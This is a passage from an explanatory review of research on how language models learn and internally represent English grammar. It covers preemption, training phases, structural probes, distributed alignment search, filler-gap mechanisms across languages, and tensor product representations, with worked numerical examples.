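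*Under the Influence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that put invented words into the training text. Models learned how a word behaves from direct evidence such as "[new word] loves herself", but not from indirect evidence. Some successes with filtered text may therefore have depended on examples that the filter missed. Misra and Mahowald tested for this with their scrambled phrases, but a successful check of one filter is little evidence that other filters work.

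### Learning what not to say

English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "\*donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. Children learn such restrictions even though adults rarely correct their grammar. One explanation, statistical preemption, is that a child keeps hearing "donated … to" where the other form would have worked equally well, and concludes that the other form is not allowed. The rival explanation, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any construction makes people reluctant to use it in a new one.

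Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tried to separate the two in language models. They measured preemption for each verb as

$$\frac{\text{uses in the usual form}+1}{\text{uses in both forms}+2}$$

and entrenchment as the logarithm of the verb's total uses. Suppose one verb occurs 98 times with "to" and never in the other form, and a second verb occurs 49 times in each. Their entrenchment is the same, but the first verb scores 0.99 for preemption and the second 0.5.

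Across 14 existing models, the less usual form had a higher surprisal when preemption was strong, and entrenchment added little. Guo and colleagues also compared 20 verbs that had one dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that had none. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the gap in surprisal between the unusual and the usual form was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a dominant competitor and 0.91 for those without. Overall frequency can't explain that difference, but another property of the verbs, such as their meaning, might.

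To test for a cause, Guo and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. They took the smallest version of GPT-2 and trained it further on 5,000 sentences per condition, using ten verbs with moderate preemption. The other experiments in this section started from random weights.

| Change in the extra training text | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Form with "to" three times as frequent | +0.73 |
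| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Form without "to" three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, balanced text | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual form actively suppresses its rival, because adding more of it had a larger effect than adding more of the rival. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because GPT-2's original training text already favoured the usual form, so extra examples of that form strengthened an existing preference, while extra examples of the rival had to overcome it.

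A more basic problem is that the gap in surprisal between the two forms can grow without the unusual form becoming any less likely. Suppose the usual form has a surprisal of 5 bits per word and the unusual one 6. If extra examples lower the usual form's surprisal to 4.3 bits, the gap grows from 1 bit to 1.7, though the unusual form's surprisal is still 6. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) made this criticism of Guo and colleagues in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, and measured only the surprisal of the unacceptable sentence.

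They trained new models, with 115 million parameters, on 26 million words of conversation between children and their carers. The test used unacceptable sentences such as "\*Tom laughed me", which competes with "Tom made me laugh". For each of six verbs, one set of models was trained on the text with the competing form removed, and another on the text with an equal number of other uses of the verb removed. If preemption is at work, the models trained without "made me laugh" should assign "\*Tom laughed me" a higher probability than the other set does, but they assigned it a lower one.

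Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the competing form raised the probability the models gave to the unacceptable one. Many other verbs allow both forms, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". If a model has linked the two constructions, training on "made me laugh" may also make it give a higher probability to "laugh" in the other construction. When the researchers removed the competing form for all verbs at once, they did find preemption, but the effect was weak.

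The two studies used different constructions, and for most of Wang and colleagues' verbs the competing form occurred fewer than 100 times. Preemption might still appear in larger models trained on more text. But the study with the stronger design gives no support for preemption by individual verbs, even though models that read the full text did prefer "Tom made me laugh". It is well established that models avoid these errors, but the mechanism remains uncertain.

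### From single words to longer sequences

Early in training, models pick up statistics much simpler than any of these rules. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with n-gram counts from their training text. They used 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers. They tested the models on over 110,000 words, in sentences that the training text did not contain.

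The models' predictions first followed the frequencies of single words. They then resembled those of a 2-gram model, a 3-gram model and so on up to a 5-gram model, the longest in the comparison. This order was the same for every model design, size and training text. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones weakened, especially in the larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues then combined three simple predictors: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Early in training, when word frequency mattered most, these predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities. They explained less later, but still at least half, even in the largest model.

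The previous four words are good evidence about the next one, so any good predictor will often match a 5-gram model's predictions. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's knowledge is shallow. Few words depend on grammatical agreement across a misleading noun, so a model could follow the hierarchical rule perfectly and hardly change the figure. The comparison shows how much of ordinary prediction a model can get right without such rules.

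Simple habits can also persist after a model has learned something better. Late in training, Michaelov and colleagues' models still gave common words too much probability compared with 5-gram counts. Ahuja and colleagues trained a network to turn statements into questions and found two competing rules in it, one hierarchical and one linear. At one point in training, the whole network followed the hierarchical rule in only 30% of the test sentences. When they switched off some of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens, the network followed the hierarchical rule every time. Switching off a different set made it always follow the linear rule.

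The researchers could still find both smaller networks for most of the training, even as the full network came closer to the hierarchical rule. They then expanded the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. The full network learned that rule within a few thousand steps, and the researchers could no longer find a part of it that followed the linear rule.

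## Finding grammatical structure inside the network

Ahuja and colleagues found two competing rules in one network, which shows that a model's output alone does not reveal how it works. To find out what form a model's grammar takes, researchers have to study its internal vectors. At first they mostly trained small classifiers to identify grammatical properties from the vectors. Many now change the vectors and check whether the model's predictions change as expected.

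### Reading a tree off the vectors

To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on many sentences, saves each word's vector at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property that people have annotated, such as whether a noun is plural. The model's own parameters stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the vectors contain some information about the property.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built a probe that reads off the structure of a whole sentence. They started from dependency trees, diagrams that link each word to the word it belongs with. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "store" comes right before "was", but it is the chef who was out of food. The tree therefore links "chef" directly to "was", while the path from "store" to "was" has four links. Hewitt and Manning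 tested whether distances between vectors could reproduce these distances in the tree:

$$d(i,j)\approx\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between words *i* and *j*, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their vectors. The matrix $B$ picks out and rescales the part of the vectors that matters for the comparison. Gradient descent uses trees drawn by people to find one $B$ for all sentences. A program then produces a tree for a new sentence by connecting all its words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.

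This worked surprisingly well for ELMo and BERT, which were then state of the art, but not for simple baselines. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on BERT and on two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. The probes recovered far more links than the raw distances between vectors did, but they were biased towards linking words that were close together. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", having three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. For the most deeply nested links, the probes did no better than the raw distances.

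These failures may come from the probes rather than the models. Even GPT-2 almost always responds to whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", despite the misleading noun "cabinet" before the verb. A probe will miss a long-distance link if the model stores it in a form that the formula above can't express.

### Random labels as a check on the probe

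A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. It has its own parameters and training data, so it might learn the answers by itself. For example, a probe for word classes could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any grammatical information in the model. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), researchers usually keep probes very small for this reason.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the problem. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and relabels the whole text accordingly. The same kind of probe then trains on these labels. Since grammar is no help in predicting them, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

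$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For word classes, they found that simple linear probes were more selective than probes with additional layers, at similar accuracy.

However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored about 94% on real word classes and 74% on random ones. This made it the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. A word's random label depends only on which word it is, and a model's vectors usually contain that information. A high score on random labels may therefore be due as much to the vectors as to the probe.

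*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors really encode the property, but the model may still not use it. In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt similarly says that a probe tests only a proxy question, namely whether the model encodes something in a way that this probe can extract. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The cats run across the yard". A probe may read "plural" off the model's vectors, but the model might have predicted "run" for some other reason.

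An experiment with a different kind of task shows that models use information at particular token positions and layers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, prompted three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with phrases such as "Two months from January is". They shifted the vector of the starting month towards that of another month. Doing this in roughly the first two thirds of the layers changed the models' preferred answers, but doing it later had little effect. In the last third, they had to change the vector of the prompt's final token instead. A probe could presumably still read "January" off the month's own vector in a late layer, but by then the model has already used that information.

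### Swapping one component

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) notes that DAS did best when Arora and colleagues compared several such methods on a large set of grammatical constructions in 2024. For subject–verb agreement, DAS changes whether the network represents the subject as singular or plural, then checks whether the predicted verb changes to match.

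1. The researcher takes two sentence beginnings that differ only in number, such as "The man near the cabinet" (the base) and "The men near the cabinet" (the source). The model should continue the base with "is" and the source with "are".
2. The model processes both, and the researcher saves its vector at the same word and layer in each, for example at "cabinet" in layer 8. These vectors are $b$ for the base and $s$ for the source.
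3. The researcher picks a direction $a$, which is a vector of length 1, and measures how far $b$ and $s$ each extend along it.
4. The model processes the base again, but this time the researcher replaces the component of $b$ along $a$ with that of $s$. Everything at right angles to $a$ stays the same.
5. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the model now prefers "are".

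Written as row vectors, the new vector is

$$b^{*}=b+(s a^{\top}-b a^{\top})\,a$$

where $b a^{\top}$ is the component of $b$ along $a$. To compute it, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The direction $a$ starts out random. Gradient descent adjusts it over many pairs of sentences to make the source's verb more likely after the swap, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher then tests the direction on new pairs.

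Suppose the vectors have only three numbers and $a$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose also that the rest of the network assigns probability only to "is" and "are", and that the component along $a$ equals the logarithm of the odds of "is" against "are".

| | Vector | Component along *a* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (singular) | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | "is", 88% |
| Source (plural) | (1, −4.5, 4) | −3 | "are", 95% |
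| Base after the swap | (−1, −3, 3) | −3 | "are", 95% |

The components differ by −3 − 2 = −5, so the swap adds −5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−3, −4, 0) to the base vector. The result leads to the same verb as the source vector, although the two vectors are different.

The third number in these vectors illustrates the weakness of probes. If it were 3 whenever the subject was singular and 4 whenever the subject was plural, a probe could use it to tell the two apart perfectly. Yet replacing the 3 with a 4 in the base would leave the prediction at 88% for "is", because the rest of this network doesn't use the third number.

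The studies below measure the effect of a swap with an odds score:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\times\frac{p^{*}(\text{are})}{p^{*}(\text{is})}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability before the swap and $p^{*}$ the probability after it. In the example, the score is 2 + 3 = 5, so the odds have shifted towards "are" by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A score of zero means that the swap did not change the odds.

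### One mechanism for seven constructions

Most linguistic theories hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share the same filler–gap dependency, even though they look different. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether these constructions also share structure inside language models. The experiments used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven constructions. The table shows how each sentence beginning should continue, and how often the construction occurred in 16,622 sentences of web text. The seventh construction is a version of the embedded question with "wonder" instead of "know".

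| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him | 308 |
| Direct question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy | 20 |
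| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy | 6 |

If the models use one mechanism for all seven constructions, a direction learned from some of them should also work in the others. Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. They also tested the directions on two controls. The first was subject–verb agreement, which links words over a similar distance but has no gap. The second compared verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs like "liked", which need an object. A direction that merely made a full stop more likely would also work on the second control.

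In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the constructions left out of training than on either control, at every word from the filler onwards. The results were similar for all three model sizes. At the verb, including the construction in the training set made no significant difference.

Whether the filler was a person or a thing did matter. Averaged over constructions, the odds score at the verb was about 11 when training and test sentences matched in this respect and about 7 when they didn't. The usual grammatical analysis treats "who" and "what" alike here, so the models' mechanism seems to depend more on particular words than the linguists' rule does.

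Transfer also varied between constructions. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work well on others, and rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models see common constructions often enough to develop a solid mechanism, which they then reuse for rare ones. However, directions from relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred little to others, and topicalization, one of the rarest, benefited little from directions learned elsewhere. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the rest. This is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

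A filler can also be more than one clause away from its gap, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions trained on sentences with one clause lost much of their effect around "said" and regained some of it by "liked". A rule that linked fillers and gaps over any distance should transfer better than these directions did.

### When "and" blocks a gap

Islands, phrases that a filler can't be linked into, allow a further test of the shared mechanism. Linguists have long held that a filler can't belong to just one of two phrases joined by "and", which is why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But people accept "I know what she looked down and saw". *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) used 33 such pairs of verb phrases, and 442 people had rated questions containing them in an earlier study. The paper measured how strongly "what" made 25 models,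 with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters, predict a gap after the second verb. The correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

Boguraev and Mahowald then looked inside three small models: GPT-2, a Pythia model and a Qwen model, the largest with about half a billion parameters. They trained directions on plain sentences such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to sentences with "and". The more strongly a model predicted a gap in a sentence, the better the direction worked. They conclude that the models use their ordinary filler–gap mechanism for these sentences, and that some phrases partly block it.

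To find what causes the blocking, they trained another set of directions on phrases that people and models clearly accepted or clearly rejected. Swapping the component along one of these directions made a model expect a gap where it otherwise wouldn't. Phrases of intermediate acceptability, most of which were not used in training, tended to fall between the accepted and rejected phrases along the same direction.

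This direction may not represent sentence structure. Ordinary word vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding sentence, were enough to tell all 16 clearly accepted and rejected phrases apart, because verbs like "look" and "go" are common in the accepted ones. When Boguraev and Mahowald passed 100,000 snippets of books through GPT-2, phrases like "crept up and stolen" fell near one end of the direction and "meat and bread" near the other. They suggest that GPT-2 distinguishes an "and" that joins steps of one event from an "and" that lists things, but acknowledge that a simpler property, such as whether the first verb takes an object, might explain the pattern.

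### Three attention heads and a test of faithfulness

An explanation of a model is faithful if it describes what the model normally does, not something peculiar to the test sentences. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) argue that earlier studies with DAS did not test faithfulness well enough, because a learned direction can fit the words and templates it was trained on. They therefore used activation patching, which requires no training. The researcher copies the whole output of one component, such as an attention head, from the source sentence into the base sentence and sees how the prediction changes.

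Kumon and Yanaka studied the same seven filler–gap constructions with a vocabulary of 4,275 words, in three Pythia and two Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, the same three attention heads stood out in every construction. These heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carry information about the filler to the verb. They also stood out in 20 questions taken from real web text. A control task, matching capital cities to countries, produced a different pattern.

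Negative polarity items are words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as the negation in "No student has liked any". Questions, "if" clauses and superlatives can also provide one. Kumon and Yanaka, however, found no common mechanism in the models across eight such contexts. Linguists have tried to explain these contexts with a single rule of meaning, but the models seem to handle them in several ways.

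To check that the three heads matter, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor in most of the filler–gap tests that had room for improvement, and it also rose for kinds of gap that they had not used to find the heads. Scores rose noticeably in other parts of BLiMP, including the tests of islands and negative polarity items. Accuracy on agreement improved only in sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads may help the model track hierarchical structure in general, not just filler–gap dependencies.

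Kumon and Yanaka also trained DAS on the same sentences and tested it on new ones with different words and slightly different templates. The learned directions generalised poorly, while activation patching gave similar results to before. The poor generalisation weakens conclusions that depend on a particular direction, including the one about "and". It does not overturn the main result of Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, because activation patching, which requires no training, also found a shared filler–gap mechanism.

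### From English to Italian and Bulgarian

A direction that works only for certain English words should not work in another language. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this in 15 languages, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They learned a direction from sentences like "The man near the cabinet is" and applied it to sentences in other languages, such as the Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola è", to see whether the verb would change to the plural "sono". They did the same for filler–gap dependencies and for the choice between "he" and "she" after a name. Not every language has every construction, so they tested each one in 7 to 13 languages.

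For all three constructions, the directions worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls. One control used a direction from a different construction, such as an agreement direction on a filler–gap sentence. The other paired the sentences with unrelated words like "dog" and "give", which a direction for number should not affect.

The researchers also tested the directions on verbs they had not been trained on, replacing "is" and "are" with "has" and "have" and making the equivalent change in other languages. For agreement, the directions still beat both controls. For filler–gap dependencies, they mostly did not significantly beat the control with unrelated words. These results partly address the worry about narrow directions in the case of agreement, but less so for filler–gap dependencies.

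Transfer was better between languages with similar grammar. The researchers measured grammatical distance with a database of syntactic features. Each increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the odds score by 0.3 to 1.0, depending on the construction and the position in the sentence. Belonging to the same language family explained less. For the one model with public training data, the amount of training text in a language was generally a poor predictor of how well its directions transferred. The language's average similarity to all the others mattered more.

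Languages with similar grammar also tend to share words and pieces of words, and the study could not separate these influences. Shared spelling can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. A direction that transfers might represent the idea of "more than one" instead of a rule of agreement, since a phrase meaning "the men" refers to more than one man in every language. The pronoun test is even less purely grammatical, because "James lied because she" can begin a correct sentence if "she" is someone else.

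### Can an intervention create what it finds?

A swap can change the model's prediction by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use to make that prediction. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this risk an "interpretability illusion".

An invented example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is −5 for singular subjects and 5 for plural ones, but later layers ignore it. The second number would push the model towards "are", but it is zero in all ordinary sentences. A singular base is then (−5, 0) and a plural source is (5, 0). DAS can learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), along which the two have components of −3 and 3. The swap adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which becomes (−1.4, 4.8). The second number is now far from zero, so the model predicts "are". The swap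 works even though the model uses neither number to choose a verb in ordinary text.

Some controls can detect this. In their study of islands, Boguraev and Mahowald also trained directions on the same sentences with the two answers exchanged, and subtracted the scores of these directions from the real ones. In the invented example, the direction (0.6, −0.8) would push the model towards "is" just as strongly, so the difference would be zero. Kumon and Yanaka's steering experiment is another useful check, because it improved the model's performance on sentences that were not used in the search. Khorasani and colleagues add that a good intervention should leave unrelated properties unchanged. For example, a swap that turns "is" into "are" should not also change the tense.

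The limited variety of test sentences is a harder problem to solve. DAS needs pairs that match word for word, so researchers generate them from templates, which makes them much less varied than ordinary writing. The 20 real sentences in Kumon and Yanaka's study are a start, but all of them contain embedded questions.

The models in these experiments are also small. The largest has 12 billion parameters, and many of the detailed results come from models with about a billion, while the largest models now have trillions. Within the range studied, size made little difference to whether models share a filler–gap mechanism. Outside researchers rarely have access to the vectors of larger commercial models. Anthropic has studied its own Claude 3.5 Haiku and, according to the survey, found that some pathways are shared between languages and others are specific to one language, and that larger models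 share more. That fits the multilingual results, though it comes from a different method and a model that is now several generations old.

Even a faithful direction is only part of a mechanism. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a separate form for exactly two things. A swap learned from English might work less well there, but we couldn't tell from that failure how the model represents "two". Likewise, a direction that signals an upcoming gap doesn't specify which word fills it. The network also needs some way to link each word to its role. Tensor product representations are one proposal for how it could do this.

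## How the network records which word plays which part

To represent "cats chase dogs", a network has to record which animal is chasing as well as which words occur. Adding the three words' vectors is not enough, because "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it arises for brains too. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that researchers nevertheless often treat a model's vector as a plain sum of the concepts it contains.

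A network could avoid the problem by having a separate vector for every combination of word and role, such as one for "cats" as subject and an unrelated one for "cats" as object. But with 40,000 words and 1,000 roles, it would need 40 million vectors, and nothing it learned about "cats" as subject would carry over to "cats" as object.

### Multiplying words by roles

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a more economical solution in 1987, the tensor product representation. Each word has one vector and each role has one vector. Smolensky calls the word a filler, because it fills the role. To bind the two, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products. The sentence is the sum of its grids:

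$$S=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its role, and $\otimes$ stands for the multiplication. Suppose that every vector has only two numbers, with cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, 2). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. "Cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&7\end{pmatrix}$$

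and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain sum of the two words would have been (3, 4) in both cases.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain how to read a word back out, called unbinding, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. Each role needs a second vector that gives 1 when multiplied with its own role's vector and 0 with any other role's. For the subject this is (2, −1), because 1×2 + 1×(−1) = 1 and 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0. Multiplying each row of the first grid by it gives 3×2 + 4×(−1) = 2 and 4×2 + 7×(−1) = 1, which is the vector for cats. The same steps on the second grid give (1, 3), the vector for dogs. The vector for reading out the object is (−1, 1).

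Unbinding is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a role for the verb would require a third number. Language models use vectors with thousands of numbers, and unbinding can still be quite accurate when the role vectors overlap somewhat.

### Why swapped sentences look alike

The two grids above are similar but not identical. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Written out as lists of four numbers, the grids for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have a similarity of 0.97. If horses = (−1, 2), the similarity between "cats chase dogs" and "horses chase dogs" is 0.89. By this measure, swapping the animals changes the grid less than replacing cats with horses does, yet unbinding recovers the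 subject perfectly in all three sentences.

The difference between the two swapped grids is (cats − dogs) ⊗ (subject − object). When the vectors for subject and object are close together, this difference is small compared with what the sentences share. Unbinding ignores the shared part and uses only the part that distinguishes the roles.

Some numbers in a model's vectors can also be very large but have little effect on what the model does. McCoy and colleagues call these rogue dimensions and warn that they can dominate cosine similarity. In the example, adding 30 as a fifth number in every sentence's vector raises both similarities to about 0.99 or more. The researchers therefore rescaled every dimension to have the same average and spread before analysing a language model.

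This may be why the transformers in Fodor and colleagues' brain study rated role-swapped sentences as so similar. McCoy and colleagues did not measure the similarity of such sentences, so the explanation is untested for those models. However, Zhang and McCoy show that a single vector for a whole sentence can record which word plays which part. They tested three models built to produce such vectors and three language models on sentences like "the actor will see the chef". Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in all six.

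### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky intended tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop something equivalent during training. They approximated a network's vector $E$ with the formula

$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the grid into a vector of the right size. The researchers decide which words go with which roles. Gradient descent then finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ that bring the formula as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The real test comes afterwards, when the researchers replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the answers stay the same.

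They began with small networks that manipulate lists of up to six letters, for example by reversing Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network encodes the list and the other half produces the answer. In ten networks of one type that had learned to reverse lists, the second half answered correctly at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. Counting positions only from the left worked poorly. Across four types of network and three tasks, average accuracy with roles counted from both ends never fell below 97%.

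A formula with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything, so it matters that some formulas failed. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbours did worse in every case, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 roles for positions counted from both ends. A formula that gave all letters the same role also did badly, except when the networks had learned to sort letters alphabetically. Sorting doesn't depend on the letters' original order, and the networks trained to sort relied on that order much less.

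In a language model, no single vector obviously represents the whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop, the first token that can draw on all of it. They used seven open models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B, Pythia 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL. For five layers of each model, they trained a separate network, the reader, to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone.

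The reader reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". It typically got more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of a set of complex sentences exactly right. With suitable roles, the formula's vectors worked at least as well as the real ones. The roles for the simple sentences were subject, verb and object. But the subject is always the second word in these sentences and the object is always the fifth, so the result can't show whether the models record grammar or just position.

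### Linear order at the full stop

In the complex sentences, a word's linear position can change while its syntactic role stays the same. In "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", "magician" is the object of the main verb, and it is the sixth word from the left and the seventh from the right. Without "polite", it is the fifth word from the left but still the object of the main verb. McCoy and colleagues fitted one formula with roles based on linear position and another with syntactic roles. The formula with linear roles was consistently accurate and did much better than the one with syntactic roles.

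The comparison might have favoured linear roles, because the reader had to write out the words in order. The researchers therefore trained new readers to write out the sentence's tree, either as phrases within phrases or as links between words. Linear roles still fitted best. They conclude that the full stop's vector mainly records word order and that the new readers probably work out the tree from that order.

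Readers often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones they had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula provides a clean one. That is plausible, but the formula also receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore details that the model's vector had partly lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how much of this information the model's own vectors retain.

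These results are evidence against the idea that a model builds a tree as it reads and stores the finished tree at the end of the sentence. They also show that recovering a tree from a vector is weak evidence that the vector is organised as a tree, since anyone who knows the grammar can usually work out the tree from the words in order. They don't rule out trees elsewhere in the network. Hewitt and Manning's probe, for example, used the vectors of all the words, not just the full stop's. Like a probe, the reader doesn't show which information the language model itself uses.

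### Six tasks for GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues next tested whether GPT-OSS could still perform six tasks using the formula's vectors. The tasks are shown here with shortened examples.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Logic | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Computer code | Add Q to the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
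| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The tourists stopped the spy. | The tourists stop the spy. |
| Question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

The actual sentences were often much longer, with relative clauses and prepositional phrases. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the logic problems, 94% of the passives and over 96% of each of the others. The researchers kept its vectors for the instructions but replaced those for the problem, at every token and in all 25 layers.

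The best formula assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones. It defined roles by the structure of the task, so the language tasks used syntactic roles such as "adjective of the object". Each role also specified which token's vector held the information, because "tall" presumably affects the vector of the noun it describes differently from the vector of a later noun. With this formula, GPT-OSS's average accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below normal. Formulas that put only one word in each vector did worse.

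Syntactic roles fit better here, although linear roles had fit better at the full stop. But in the language tasks the advantage of syntactic roles was small, and their formula had somewhat more roles to adjust (1,130 against 993 for the passive). The better fit alone is therefore not strong evidence for syntactic roles.

### Moving an adjective

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one word–role pair and add another. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the pair for "polite" as the object's adjective from GPT-OSS's own vectors and added the pair for "polite" as the subject's adjective. If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists" when it puts the sentence into the present tense. Distributed alignment search learns a direction by making swaps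 succeed, but McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula only to match the model's vectors, so whether an edit works is a separate test of the formula.

Edits that moved an adjective in the present-tense task worked 98% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though this sometimes meant a verb had to change from singular to plural. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks was 90.3%.

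The researchers could usually replace one word with another by editing only the original word's vector. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other tokens. GPT-OSS thus seems to record a word's identity mostly in the word's own vector, but spread information about its role across the vectors of many tokens.

An edit might still succeed by changing only the adjective's linear position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

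- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself, while in the second it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If GPT-OSS recorded only linear position, the edit made for one sentence should also work in the other. In the present-tense task, edits made for the matching sentence type always worked for this pair of types, and edits swapped between the two types never did.

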